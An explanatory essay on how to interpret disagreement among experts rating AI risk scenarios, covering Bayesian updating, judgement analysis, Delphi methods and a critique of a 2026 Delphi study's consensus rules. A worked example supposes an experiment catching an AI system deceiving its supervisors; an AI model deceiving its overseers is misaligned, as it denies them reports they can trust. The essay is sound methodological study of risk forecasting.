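# Interpreting Disagreement Among Expert Forecasters Who Rate AI Risk Scenarios

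## What disagreement on an expert panel can mean

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely the next one is, so governments, companies and researchers ask panels of experts. They give each panel a set of scenarios, which are courses of events or types of harm, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Each member rates the scenarios on one or more criteria, such as how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, or who is responsible for preventing it. Members often add a rationale, the written reason for a rating. Many panels are Delphi studies, surveys in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The ratings often differ widely, and anyone who uses them has to decide what the differences mean.

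Suppose a panel rates the chance that AI systems escape their developers' control and cause a catastrophe within the next 25 years. One member, Ana, says 2%, and another, Ben, says 40%. The average of their answers is 21%, which neither of them believes, and it doesn't show whether they disagree at all. If Ana misread the question and gave the chance per year, her 2% comes to 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, over the whole period, and she and Ben would hold the same view.

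### Five sources of a gap

A misread question is one possible explanation for the two numbers. There are at least four others, and each calls for a different response from whoever runs the panel.

| Source of the gap | How it could separate Ana from Ben | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Ana gives a yearly chance, Ben the chance over 25 years | Clarify the question and ask again |
| Different use of the scale | Ben rates every scenario on the list high, Ana rates every one low | Rescale: compare each rating with the same expert's other ratings |
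| Different information | Ben has seen unpublished safety tests that Ana has not | Share the tests and ask again |
| Different evidential assumptions | Both know the tests, but only Ben thinks they show how future systems will behave | Investigate: find the assumption and look for evidence that bears on it |
| Different values | Ana counts only mass death as a catastrophe, Ben also counts a permanent dictatorship | Report both answers and leave the choice to the reader |

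A rating error is a rating that differs from what the expert would have given if they had understood the question and answered carefully. Ana's yearly figure is one, and so are typing slips and tired guesses. Ben's habit of rating everything high is a level difference. Rescaling his ratings removes it, but if he rates everything high because he thinks AI makes everything more dangerous, rescaling also removes his opinion. An evidential assumption is a belief about which evidence counts and how much, such as whether past technologies are a guide to AI. A panel has a subgroup disagreement when groups of experts differ consistently and the members of each group give similar ratings.

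Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, study people who label online comments as toxic or harmless. They suggest that giving raters more context, expertise and time should reduce disagreement caused by error but not disagreement caused by differing beliefs. They concede that separating the two is not straightforward. It is even harder on a panel rating AI risk, because new information also changes the ratings of experts who made no mistake and simply hadn't seen it.

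Real disagreements have several sources at once. *What to Do When the Experts Disagree* (Stoto, 1982) compared three risk assessments of a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Point Conception, California. Science Applications, a consultancy working for the company that wanted to build the terminal, put the chance of an accident killing 10 to 100 people at one in 29 billion per year. Arthur D. Little, working for the state's utility regulator, put the chance of an accident with ten or more casualties at about one in 100 million, nearly 300 times higher. The third assessment, by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, reported its results in different units from the other two.

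Part of this spread was spurious, in Stoto's term, because the analysts were describing different situations. The federal agency considered only ship accidents, while the two consultancies also included the transfer and storage of the gas. Assumptions about how many people lived within reach of a fire ranged from 15 to 90. Stoto warns that analysts usually cannot fix such differences afterwards without redoing their calculations almost from scratch, so the experts should agree on the target in advance. A Delphi organiser can put a clearer question to Ana in the next round, but faces the same problem once the panel has closed.

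No amount of clarification would have removed the rest of the spread. Nobody had hard data on how likely a person inside a gas cloud is to ignite it. The federal agency put the probability at 0.0025, and Science Applications put it at 0.1, which is 40 times higher. All three teams also built their models of drifting gas on the same data from small spills, yet two found that the cloud travels further when the wind drops, and the third found the opposite. Sharing information would not have resolved this disagreement, because the teams were already using the same data.

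Stoto also describes experts who shade their figures, either to please a client or to be on the safe side. An AI researcher who believes 5% but writes 20%, for fear that officials will ignore 5%, is doing the second. Values then affect a rating of likelihood, and they can do so even when experts report what they believe. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* points out that most quantitative measures of risk combine the probability of a harm and its undesirability into one number, and according to *Science, Values, & Risk*, even technical estimates depend on a judgement about which consequences to include. It helps to rate likelihood and severity separately and to define "catastrophe", although the organiser who writes the definition then makes the value choice for everyone.

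How much of this disagreement counts as a mistake depends on the criterion. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, distinguish questions that have an objective answer, where analysts treat disagreement as noise around the truth, from questions that don't, where they treat it as a valid difference in perspective. Experts on an AI panel usually answer both kinds. The catastrophe in Ana and Ben's scenario will either happen within 25 years or not, but who ought to bear most responsibility for preventing it is at least partly a matter of values. Even for the first question, "noise" is a poor word for Ana and Ben's disagreement, because careful people can easily differ about an answer that nobody can know yet.

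### Different weights and unsteady weights

An older view holds that consensus is part of what makes people experts, so if Ana and Ben are far apart, at least one of them must be incompetent or biased. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to a 1974 paper by Einhorn and contrasts it with the work of Mumpower and Stewart, who in 1996 attributed much expert disagreement to the limits of human judgement. According to the summary of their account in *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022), experts have to decide how to define a problem, which variables matter, which of them cause which, and how to combine them, and they may do this by analysis or by intuition. Competent and honest people can differ on each of these decisions.

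The psychologist Kenneth Hammond had already developed judgement analysis, a way to measure such differences. The researcher shows an expert many cases, each described by the same few cues, and records a judgement on each case. A regression of the judgements on the cues gives the weight the expert puts on each cue. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study in which ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Models fitted to half the patients predicted the clinicians' judgements of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. The weights differed between clinicians, some of whom relied on cues unrelated to intelligence while others ignored relevant cues.

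Those researchers could identify the bad cues because they had IQ scores to check against. A second study had no such outcome, so Hammond compared a medic's fitted model with a psychologist's to see where the two agreed. A panel on AI catastrophe also has no outcome to check against. Comparing Ana's and Ben's models can show that they weigh things differently, but not who weighs them correctly.

The method does separate two kinds of disagreement that look identical in a spreadsheet. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain that the share of variance the regression accounts for measures how consistently a judge uses the cues, and the remainder measures inconsistency. For two judges, a simplified form of Hammond's equation is

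r = G × R₁ × R₂

where r is the correlation between their ratings, G is the correlation between the ratings their two fitted models predict, and R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each judge sticks to his or her own model. (The full equation has a second term, for agreement that the models miss.) Suppose Ana and Ben weigh everything identically, so that G = 1, but each applies the weights unsteadily, with R = 0.7. Their ratings then correlate at only 0.49. Now suppose both are perfectly steady but hold different principles, with G = 0.49. The correlation is again 0.49. Asking them to take more care would help in the first situation and be useless in the second. Level differences don't show up in r at all: if Ben always answers 38 points above Ana, r is 1.

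Few AI panels can run the full procedure, because it needs dozens of cases described using the same cues, and most panels rate a short list of scenarios that have little in common. The feedback it produces is still worth imitating. Doherty and colleagues report that showing people their own weights has helped resolve disagreements, and a good rationale gives the other panellists a rough idea of the forecaster's weights.

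### How the same facts can lead to 2% and to 40%

Hammond, Anderson and colleagues (1984), in *Improving Scientists’ Judgments of Risk*, argued that scientists disagree about risks because they use intuition to carry results from the laboratory over to circumstances that nobody has yet studied. Ana and Ben have to do exactly this when they reason from today's AI systems to later ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where their paths can part. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ana's 2% is odds of 1:49 and Ben's 40% is odds of 2:3. The rule is

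posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the catastrophe before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

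Suppose the evidence is a published experiment in which developers caught an AI system deceiving its human supervisors. Ana and Ben have both read the paper and accept every fact in it.

| Where they differ | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the prior | 1:199 × 4 = 4:199, about 2% | 1:6 × 4 = 4:6, or 40% |
| Only in the weight of the experiment | 1:9 × 1/5 = 1:45, about 2% | 1:9 × 6 = 6:9, or 40% |

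In the upper row, Ana and Ben both find the experiment fairly alarming and give it a likelihood ratio of 4. Ana started at 0.5%, perhaps because she compared AI with earlier technologies that people feared and then lived with. Ben started at about 14%, perhaps because he found no earlier technology similar enough to go by. In the lower row, both started at 10% but read the result in opposite directions, as the gas analysts did with their spill data. Ben thinks this kind of deception is six times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe. Ana notices that the developers caught it, and thinks such catches are five times as likely in a world where supervision works.

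Neither forecaster has made an arithmetical mistake, and rereading the experiment won't make them agree. To find out which row applies, an organiser can ask each of them what they would have forecast before the experiment, and how surprised they would have been by the result if no catastrophe were coming.

New evidence reduces disagreement less than one might hope, even when both forecasters give it the same weight. If Ana and Ben each assign a new finding a likelihood ratio of 100, Ana moves to 67% and Ben to more than 98%. Ben's odds are still about 33 times Ana's, because Bayes' rule multiplied both by 100.

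Small differences in weight also compound. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 2% and see the results of three experiments. If Ana considers all three uninformative and Ben gives each a likelihood ratio of 3.2, she stays at 2% and he ends at 40%. Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the experiments are independent, given whether the catastrophe will happen. If all three used the same flawed test, Ben has counted one piece of evidence three times. If everyone who rates like Ben has done so too, the subgroup has a shared error, a mistake that all its members make in the same direction. In the ratings, this error would look the same as a considered difference in evidential assumptions.

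### Disagreement and uncertainty

Two panels can have the same average forecast even if the members of one agree that they don't know and the members of the other are confident but disagree widely. For example, all ten members of one panel might give a best guess of 21% and say that anything from 1% to 60% would be reasonable. On another panel of ten, five members might be sure that the figure is close to 2% and five that it is close to 40%. Both panels average 21%.

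A survey that collects only one number per expert cannot distinguish the two panels. For this reason, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked each expert to spread their probability across five levels of severity. Verbal ratings are no substitute for these probabilities. Stoto objects that "the risk is low" means different things to different people, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also treats purely verbal statements of uncertainty as inadequate.

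In *Elicitation from Large, Heterogeneous Expert Panels*, Hoffmann, Fischbeck and colleagues (2007) asked experts which foods cause the illnesses that eleven major pathogens produce in the United States, and measured separately how far the experts agreed and how unsure each one was. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the two measures together help to show which kind of action suits a risk. If the experts on an AI panel agree that they don't know, it may make sense to fund research into the scenario itself. Such research can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which Deroover and colleagues distinguish from the randomness of the world. If the panel is split into two confident camps, general research may not change either camp's view, and the money is better spent on studying the particular assumption that divides them.

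Sometimes the gap makes no difference to the decision. If a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, then at a price of $1 billion it is worth buying, on expected cost alone, when the chance of the catastrophe exceeds 1%. Ana and Ben would both buy it. At $10 billion the threshold is 10%, and only Ben would buy it. An official who uses the average of 21% will buy the safeguard and may believe that the panel recommended it, although she has in fact sided with Ben.

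According to Stoto, the spread also lets a decision-maker see when an interested party is relying on a figure that no expert supports. But he cautions that with only a few assessments, there may be a substantial chance that the next expert's would fall outside their range.

Readers who see only the spread of forecasts will guess at the reasons for it. Dieckmann and colleagues asked 342 Americans about expert forecasts on 56 topics, from crime to climate change. Among people who scored lower on tests of reasoning and numeracy, perceived disagreement was associated with doubts about the experts' competence, though that association explained only 11% of the variation between topics. People who said they knew the subject well tended to suspect bias. Higher scorers pointed to complexity, chance and bias. The explanations offered to participants did not include a misread question, which could account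 for the whole gap between Ana and Ben.

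## How a Delphi panel rates scenarios and declares consensus

If Ana misread the question, a Delphi study gives her a good chance of finding out. Suppose she answers 2%. In the next round she sees that most of the panel answered above 20% and reads in their rationales that they had the whole 25 years in mind, so she raises her answer to 40%. The same feedback could lead her to make that change even if she had understood the question, either because the others' arguments convinced her or because she got tired of being the odd one out. The organiser's spreadsheet would show the same two numbers in all three cases.

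### Consensus and dissent as goals

Researchers at RAND, a think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and named it after the Greek oracle. RAND had earlier looked for the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which it could check against results within a day, a check that military planners didn't have. According to *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of the method and its variants, the first notable use of Delphi was in a Cold War project funded by the US Air Force.

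According to Khodyakov (2023), the first journal article on the method was *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, by the RAND researchers Dalkey and Helmer (1963). They wanted to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) named three basic features of the method: anonymous answers, feedback between rounds, and a final statistic, such as the median (the middle answer, in order of size), that represents the group's opinion.

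That feature is awkward when the group has no single opinion. Murray Turoff, who edited *The Delphi Method* (1975) with Harold Linstone, proposed a variant for such situations called the policy Delphi. Its organiser looks for the strongest opposing views and does not try to reconcile them. For Ana and Ben's catastrophe, the organiser would ask Ana for the strongest argument for a low figure and Ben for the strongest argument for a high one, circulate both, and let the rest of the panel criticise them. This produces a set of positions with supporting arguments, so it does not suit an official who wants a number.

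### From recruitment to the last round

Most panels on AI risk follow the older model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2026 study of 272 experts by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, is a good example of the procedure because they published their design decisions, data and many of the experts' comments.

The organiser first decides who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people they invited from their own database or on a participant's recommendation, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or put themselves forward. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. People who volunteer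 for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and no later step of a Delphi study can correct for that.

The scenarios in the study were 24 types of harm, which Saeri and colleagues call risks, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The categories are broad, so two experts can rate the same one while thinking of very different events. For example, "Weapons & cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool. Finer categories would have added questions to a survey that was already long. Experts rated the likelihood and severity of each harm, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to it, and how responsible each actor was for addressing it.

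The organiser then anchors the scale, which means telling the experts what each level stands for. The study had five levels of severity, defined for ten areas of harm. For two of those areas the definitions were roughly these:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
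| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The survey originally counted losses of $10 billion or more as catastrophic. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found this threshold too low because some risks already cause that much damage in a year. The researchers raised it, which left a gap between levels 4 and 5. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the highest level that applied.

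In the first round, in September 2025, each expert spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each one was by 2030. They did this once for "Business as Usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "Pragmatic Mitigations", with cost-effective measures by companies and governments. They gave vulnerability and responsibility a single rating each, from 1 to 5, and could add a rationale. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, except in a final question about their top concerns, so 163 people were available to judge the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 to judge environmental harm.

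In October the experts received histograms of the first-round ratings, one another's comments with the names removed, and summaries of those comments. The example summary that Saeri and colleagues reproduce is labeled "AI-Generated". The experts could then revise their ratings, and they repeated the process in November.

The organiser also has to decide when to stop. Saeri and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three. In the usual procedure, as described by Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*, experts revise until their answers converge. The drawback is that an organiser who keeps asking until the experts agree will report agreement unless the money runs out first, which can happen quickly. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

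### What the 272 experts answered

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the chances from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%: those two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

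These percentages are averages. Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus rule to the severity ratings, because the rule needs a single rating from each expert and these ratings were spreads of 100 points. "Experts judged the risk at 21.5%" therefore doesn't mean that the experts agreed on 21.5%, or on anything near it.

The 95% interval around that figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is easy to misread in the same way. It shows how much the average might shift with another sample of similar experts, not how much the experts differ. But their spread can be roughly estimated from the interval. About 120 of them claimed expertise on dangerous capabilities, and with roughly that many raters, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between individual answers. Nobody can answer below 0%, which is 21.5 points under the average, so a standard deviation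 of 25 requires some experts to have answered above 43%.

Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by mean severity, a second kind of average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of the calculation. An expert who puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic has an expected severity of

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

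The formula treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from negligible to minor is worth thousands of dollars and the step from severe to catastrophic is worth billions. It can also give experts with very different views the same score. If Ana is certain that the harm will be substantial, and Ben gives negligible and catastrophic harm a 50% chance each, both have an expected severity of 3. The five highest-ranked risks in the study score from 3.44 to 3.49, but their average chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. For readers who mainly care about catastrophes, these probabilities are more useful than the ranking.

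Risks are also hard to compare because different people rated different risks. The 34 experts on environmental harm may be more pessimistic in general than the 84 on weapons and cyberattacks, or they may know how bad environmental harm is. However, every expert also picked the three risks, out of all 24, that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of the experts picked. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be swayed by vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale leaves out.

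### Where agreement was weakest

The experts agreed most about the vulnerability and responsibility of actors at the extremes of the scale, and much less about those in the middle. They rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it. On severity, most experts' expected harm was close to "substantial", but they differed sharply in how many of their 100 points they put on catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of humans) and dangerous capabilities.

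One expert's comment on misalignment shows how such a difference can arise. This expert expects the next five years to bring many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, and many smaller failures. The expert adds that someone who expects a single superintelligence would see the outcome as more binary, with the system either working or causing a catastrophe. Two such experts could have the same expected severity even if the first put most of their points in the middle of the scale and the second split theirs between the ends.

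Saeri and colleagues consider the disputes about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what. They consider the disputes about responsibility largely normative, because the answer depends on how people weigh direct against indirect causes and where they think liability should lie. This is a sensible first division that helps an organiser see where more research is likely to help, but the disputes about responsibility may also be partly empirical. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and the last two are at least partly matters of fact. For example, one expert held the companies that provide computing infrastructure highly responsible for discrimination by AI, because the price they charge for bias checks affects whether their customers use them. Another didn't see how anyone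 could hold these companies responsible without giving up on privacy. A researcher could measure how customers respond to the price of a bias check, but not how much privacy is worth giving up for less discrimination.

Other disputes about responsibility seem to concern the meaning of the word. One expert rated governments and regulators as "minimally responsible" for fraud and compared the opposite view to saying that "judges are responsible for crimes being committed". In this expert's view, a regulator's job is to make somebody else deal with the risk. An expert who calls regulators "primarily responsible" may well want the same laws as this one.

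### Three versions of one consensus rule

A consensus rule determines whether a panel's ratings are close enough to count as agreement. All versions of the rule in this study require at least 90% of the ratings to lie within one point of the median. Saeri and colleagues add in their methods section that more than 60% must lie exactly on the median, but they give the figure as more than 50% when they explain the design in the supplement. The notes to the figures that mark which items reached consensus omit this second condition.

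Suppose 20 experts rate how responsible AI users are for a certain risk, where 2 means "minimally", 3 means "moderately" and 4 means "highly" responsible. Ten answer 2 and ten answer 4, so the median is 3. Every rating is within one point of the median, so without a second condition the panel would have a consensus that users are moderately responsible, even though none of the experts gave that rating.

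| Ratings by 20 experts | Median | Within one point | On the median | 90% condition only | Plus over 50% | Plus over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 2s, ten 4s | 3 | 100% | 0% | Consensus | None | None |
| Nine 2s, eleven 4s | 4 | 55% | 55% | None | None | None |
| Ten 3s, ten 4s | 3.5 | 100% | 0% | Consensus | None | None |
| Eleven 3s, nine 4s | 3 | 100% | 55% | Consensus | Consensus | None |
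| Two 1s, eighteen 5s | 5 | 90% | 90% | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |

In the second row, a single expert's switch from 2 to 4 is enough to end the consensus under the weakest version, because the median moves to 4 and nine ratings are then two points away from it. A split panel can also count as a consensus when the median is a rating that someone gave. If a 21st expert joined the panel in the first row and answered 3, the median would still be 3, and everyone else would again be within one point of it.

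The second condition also has faults. In the third row, no two experts are more than one point apart, which most people would call agreement, but the item fails because nobody can choose a rating of 3.5, the median. The last row passes all three versions even though two experts chose the opposite end of the scale. They may have misread the scale or know something that the other 18 don't. A consensus rule gives the same result in either case, so an organiser who wants to know which explanation is right has to read their rationales.

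Saeri and colleagues call their threshold conservative and say that items which meet it reflect genuine agreement rather than an artefact of aggregation. The 60% condition makes that claim reasonable, at least about most of the panel. The first row shows that a threshold without a second condition would not support it.

The choice of rule also affects one of the study's findings about agreement. Consensus was reached on 81% of the items with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of 3, "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree more about who is moderately vulnerable. But 5 is the top of the scale, so the median can be 5 only if more than half of the experts answered 5. Every such item therefore meets the 50% condition automatically and is close to meeting the 60% one. An item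 with a median of 3 doesn't automatically meet the 50% condition, since its median may be the midpoint between experts who answered 2 and experts who answered 4.

If the two percentages come from a version with a second condition, part of the contrast comes from the rule. If they come from the version without one, the contrast is more impressive, because "within one point" covers three of the five possible answers around a 3 but only two around a 5. Even so, the experts might not find moderate cases harder to judge. Some items may have ended up in the middle because the experts disagreed about them. The data are public, so anyone can apply all three versions and count how many verdicts change. Organisers of new panels can make this check unnecessary by fixing one rule before the first round and publishing the distribution of ratings next to every verdict.

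### Why stable ratings are weak evidence of agreement

Saeri and colleagues hope that several rounds will help to distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence. Experts who differed because of a misunderstanding should correct themselves, and any agreement that remains at the end should be more likely to last. But a panel can be stable without agreeing. If ten experts answer 2 and ten answer 4 in all three rounds, the panel is as divided at the end as it was at the start, and a fourth round would probably not change that.

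Even when the experts' ratings move closer together, the organiser can't tell from the ratings why they moved. The classic procedure puts pressure on experts to move towards the middle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a series of four questionnaires in which only experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the answers, have to defend or re-evaluate them. If Ana's 2% is outside the range, she can write a paragraph defending it or, with less effort, change it to 10%. Dalkey reports that the spread of answers shrank from round to round in most of RAND's experiments, as one would expect whether experts were learning from each other or giving in.

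Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform. Ana can't defer to the most famous person on the panel if she doesn't know which answer is his, but a histogram still shows her when no one else shares her rating. In the comments from the 2026 study, one expert agreed with the other comments on risks from interacting AI systems and raised the vulnerability of education from "minimally" to "highly", explaining how such systems could leak student records and spread errors through course materials. Another, who considered every actor highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". These comments can't show which reaction was more common, because Saeri and colleagues selected three to five excerpts per risk for qualities such as clarity and concreteness.

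Moving towards the group can be reasonable. If 19 well-informed people disagree with Ana, that is evidence that she has missed something. But once she has adjusted her rating to theirs, it no longer counts as independent support for their view. A reader who treats 20 similar final-round ratings as 20 separate confirmations is counting some of the evidence several times, as Ben did when he treated three experiments with the same flawed test as independent.

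A panel can also reach consensus without anyone changing their mind, if enough dissenters drop out. Suppose 15 of 20 experts answer 4 and five answer 1. Only 75% of the ratings are within one point of the median, so there is no consensus. If four of the five dissenters then leave, perhaps because they feel ignored, 15 of the remaining 16 experts answer 4, and the item passes every version of the rule. Losing four experts out of 20 is not unusual. In the 2026 study, 58 of the 272 experts, or 21%, missed at least one round. They may have been busy rather than frustrated. An organiser can check whether dissenters were more likely to leave by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left with those of the experts who stayed.

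Finally, ratings can be stable because experts did not reconsider them. To save the experts time, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each person's earlier answers in the later rounds. Suppose 100 experts return for the second round, 80 keep their old answers without reconsidering them, and 10 of the other 20 change their rating. The organiser will find that 90% of the ratings were stable, although half of the experts who reconsidered changed their minds. Besides saving time, pre-filling makes experts less likely to drift towards the majority, because they can keep an old answer by doing nothing.

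To separate these effects, an organiser can show the group's answers to a random half of the panel and ask the other half to reconsider without them. If both halves change their answers equally often, the feedback probably didn't cause the changes. The organiser can also record whether each expert actively confirmed an old answer or merely left it in place, and ask everyone who changes a rating why they did so.

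### Whether revision makes the answers more accurate

Early experiments suggested that revision usually makes a panel more accurate. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported a large set of experiments at RAND in which students estimated almanac-style facts. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's answers more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental literature in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of individual first answers in most of the studies that compared the two.

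A shrinking spread doesn't prove that the forecasts have improved, because that depends on which experts changed theirs. Suppose five experts forecast a catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%, and the two highest forecasters have seen safety tests that the others haven't.

| | Forecasts | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% | 10% | 38 points |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20%, 25% | 10% | 19 points |
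| The first three read about the tests and revise | 21%, 25%, 28%, 30%, 40% | 28% | 19 points |

In both second rounds, the experts' forecasts are spread half as widely as in the first. In the middle row, the experts only compromised and the median didn't move, so it is as accurate as before, although it looks better supported. In the last row, they shared information, and if the tests are good evidence, the new median is better than the old one.

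Feedback therefore helps most when panelists who know more keep their estimates and those who know less change theirs. This pattern seems plausible for almanac questions, where someone who has seen the figure has good reason to be confident. It is much less obvious for AI catastrophes, because nobody has seen the answer and an expert may hold firm out of knowledge, temperament or a public commitment to a position.

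Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, was far more hostile. He judged conventional Delphi by the standards of experimental design and psychological testing, concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. The summary of his book *Delphi Critique* criticizes "manipulated group suggestion" and reports considerable evidence that in most cases experts' results cannot be distinguished from laypeople's. Given the later experiments, his verdict is too harsh to apply to all uses of Delphi. But the experiments that counter it used questions with known answers, so much of his criticism still applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

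Newer work on panels of language models doesn't show whether a second round makes estimates more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz gave five AI "experts" different professional backgrounds and had them estimate how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Estimates from the two strongest models correlated with the measured success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, but each panel answered only once, without feedback. They used two rounds only when comparing AI panels with human ones, on questions such as sea level rise by 2300, where no measured result can yet show whether the second answer was better than the first.

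## Finding rating errors

The organiser of a panel on AI catastrophes can't wait for events to show which ratings were mistaken. But the organiser can detect many mistakes by looking for ratings that conflict with the question, the same expert's other answers or the expert's stated rationale. The question is the first thing to check, because if it has two reasonable readings, careful experts will answer differently and the organiser may mistake this for carelessness.

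### Faults in the question

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, uses a severity scale with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked whether to rate these as "severe" or "catastrophic". Two experts who are both certain of a $50 billion loss could give different ratings, one putting all 100 points on "severe" and the other putting all 100 on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues knew about the gap but judged that a sixth level would add too little precision to justify the extra work for experts. They could have closed the gap without a new level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

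The scale is also unclear about the period over which losses add up. Several comments mention a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which isn't on the scale. At least one commenter apparently reached this figure by adding up losses over the study's whole horizon, not by reading carelessly. The same comment doubts that anyone could keep the losses below $100 billion in five years, which averages $20 billion a year. On this reading, fraud that costs $20 billion a year is catastrophic even if it never gets worse. An expert who has a single year in mind would look for a loss five times as large.

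Another expert seems to have read the 100 points as shares of incidents, and expected "frequent minor harms, with occasional substantial/severe cases". Others assigned 0% to negligible harm because greater harm has already happened, which makes sense only if the points describe the overall result. Five points on "catastrophic" would mean that one in twenty incidents is catastrophic under the first reading, and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe under the second.

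One expert asked whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that is too optimistic for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The harm is considerable if a rater simply counts these deaths, but it looks smaller if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lose a year's work, the loss is catastrophic by the study's standard, even if society is flourishing. A rater who subtracts society's gains from that loss may not consider the outcome catastrophic.

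Experts also differed on whether to count harm that one risk causes through another. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low chance of harm because they thought its effects should be counted under the risks it leads to.

The "Pragmatic Mitigations" scenario left each expert to imagine a policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers, but they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different measures. One expert listed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before deployment. Another expected much of the reduction in risk to come from slowing down AI progress, which few people would call low-cost. A third objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that nobody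 in nuclear safety cuts costs on security. The lower chances of catastrophe that experts gave for this scenario therefore don't measure the effect of any particular policy. An organiser who wants to avoid anchoring can ask each expert to list the measures they assumed, and then compare experts who assumed similar ones.

The item on the welfare of AI systems had a more basic problem, because none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. One expert considered only whether AI systems could suffer, and thought it almost certain that they could not. Another also expected harm from people who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant. They were right to do so, because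 the experts answered different questions and no statistical correction can make their ratings comparable.

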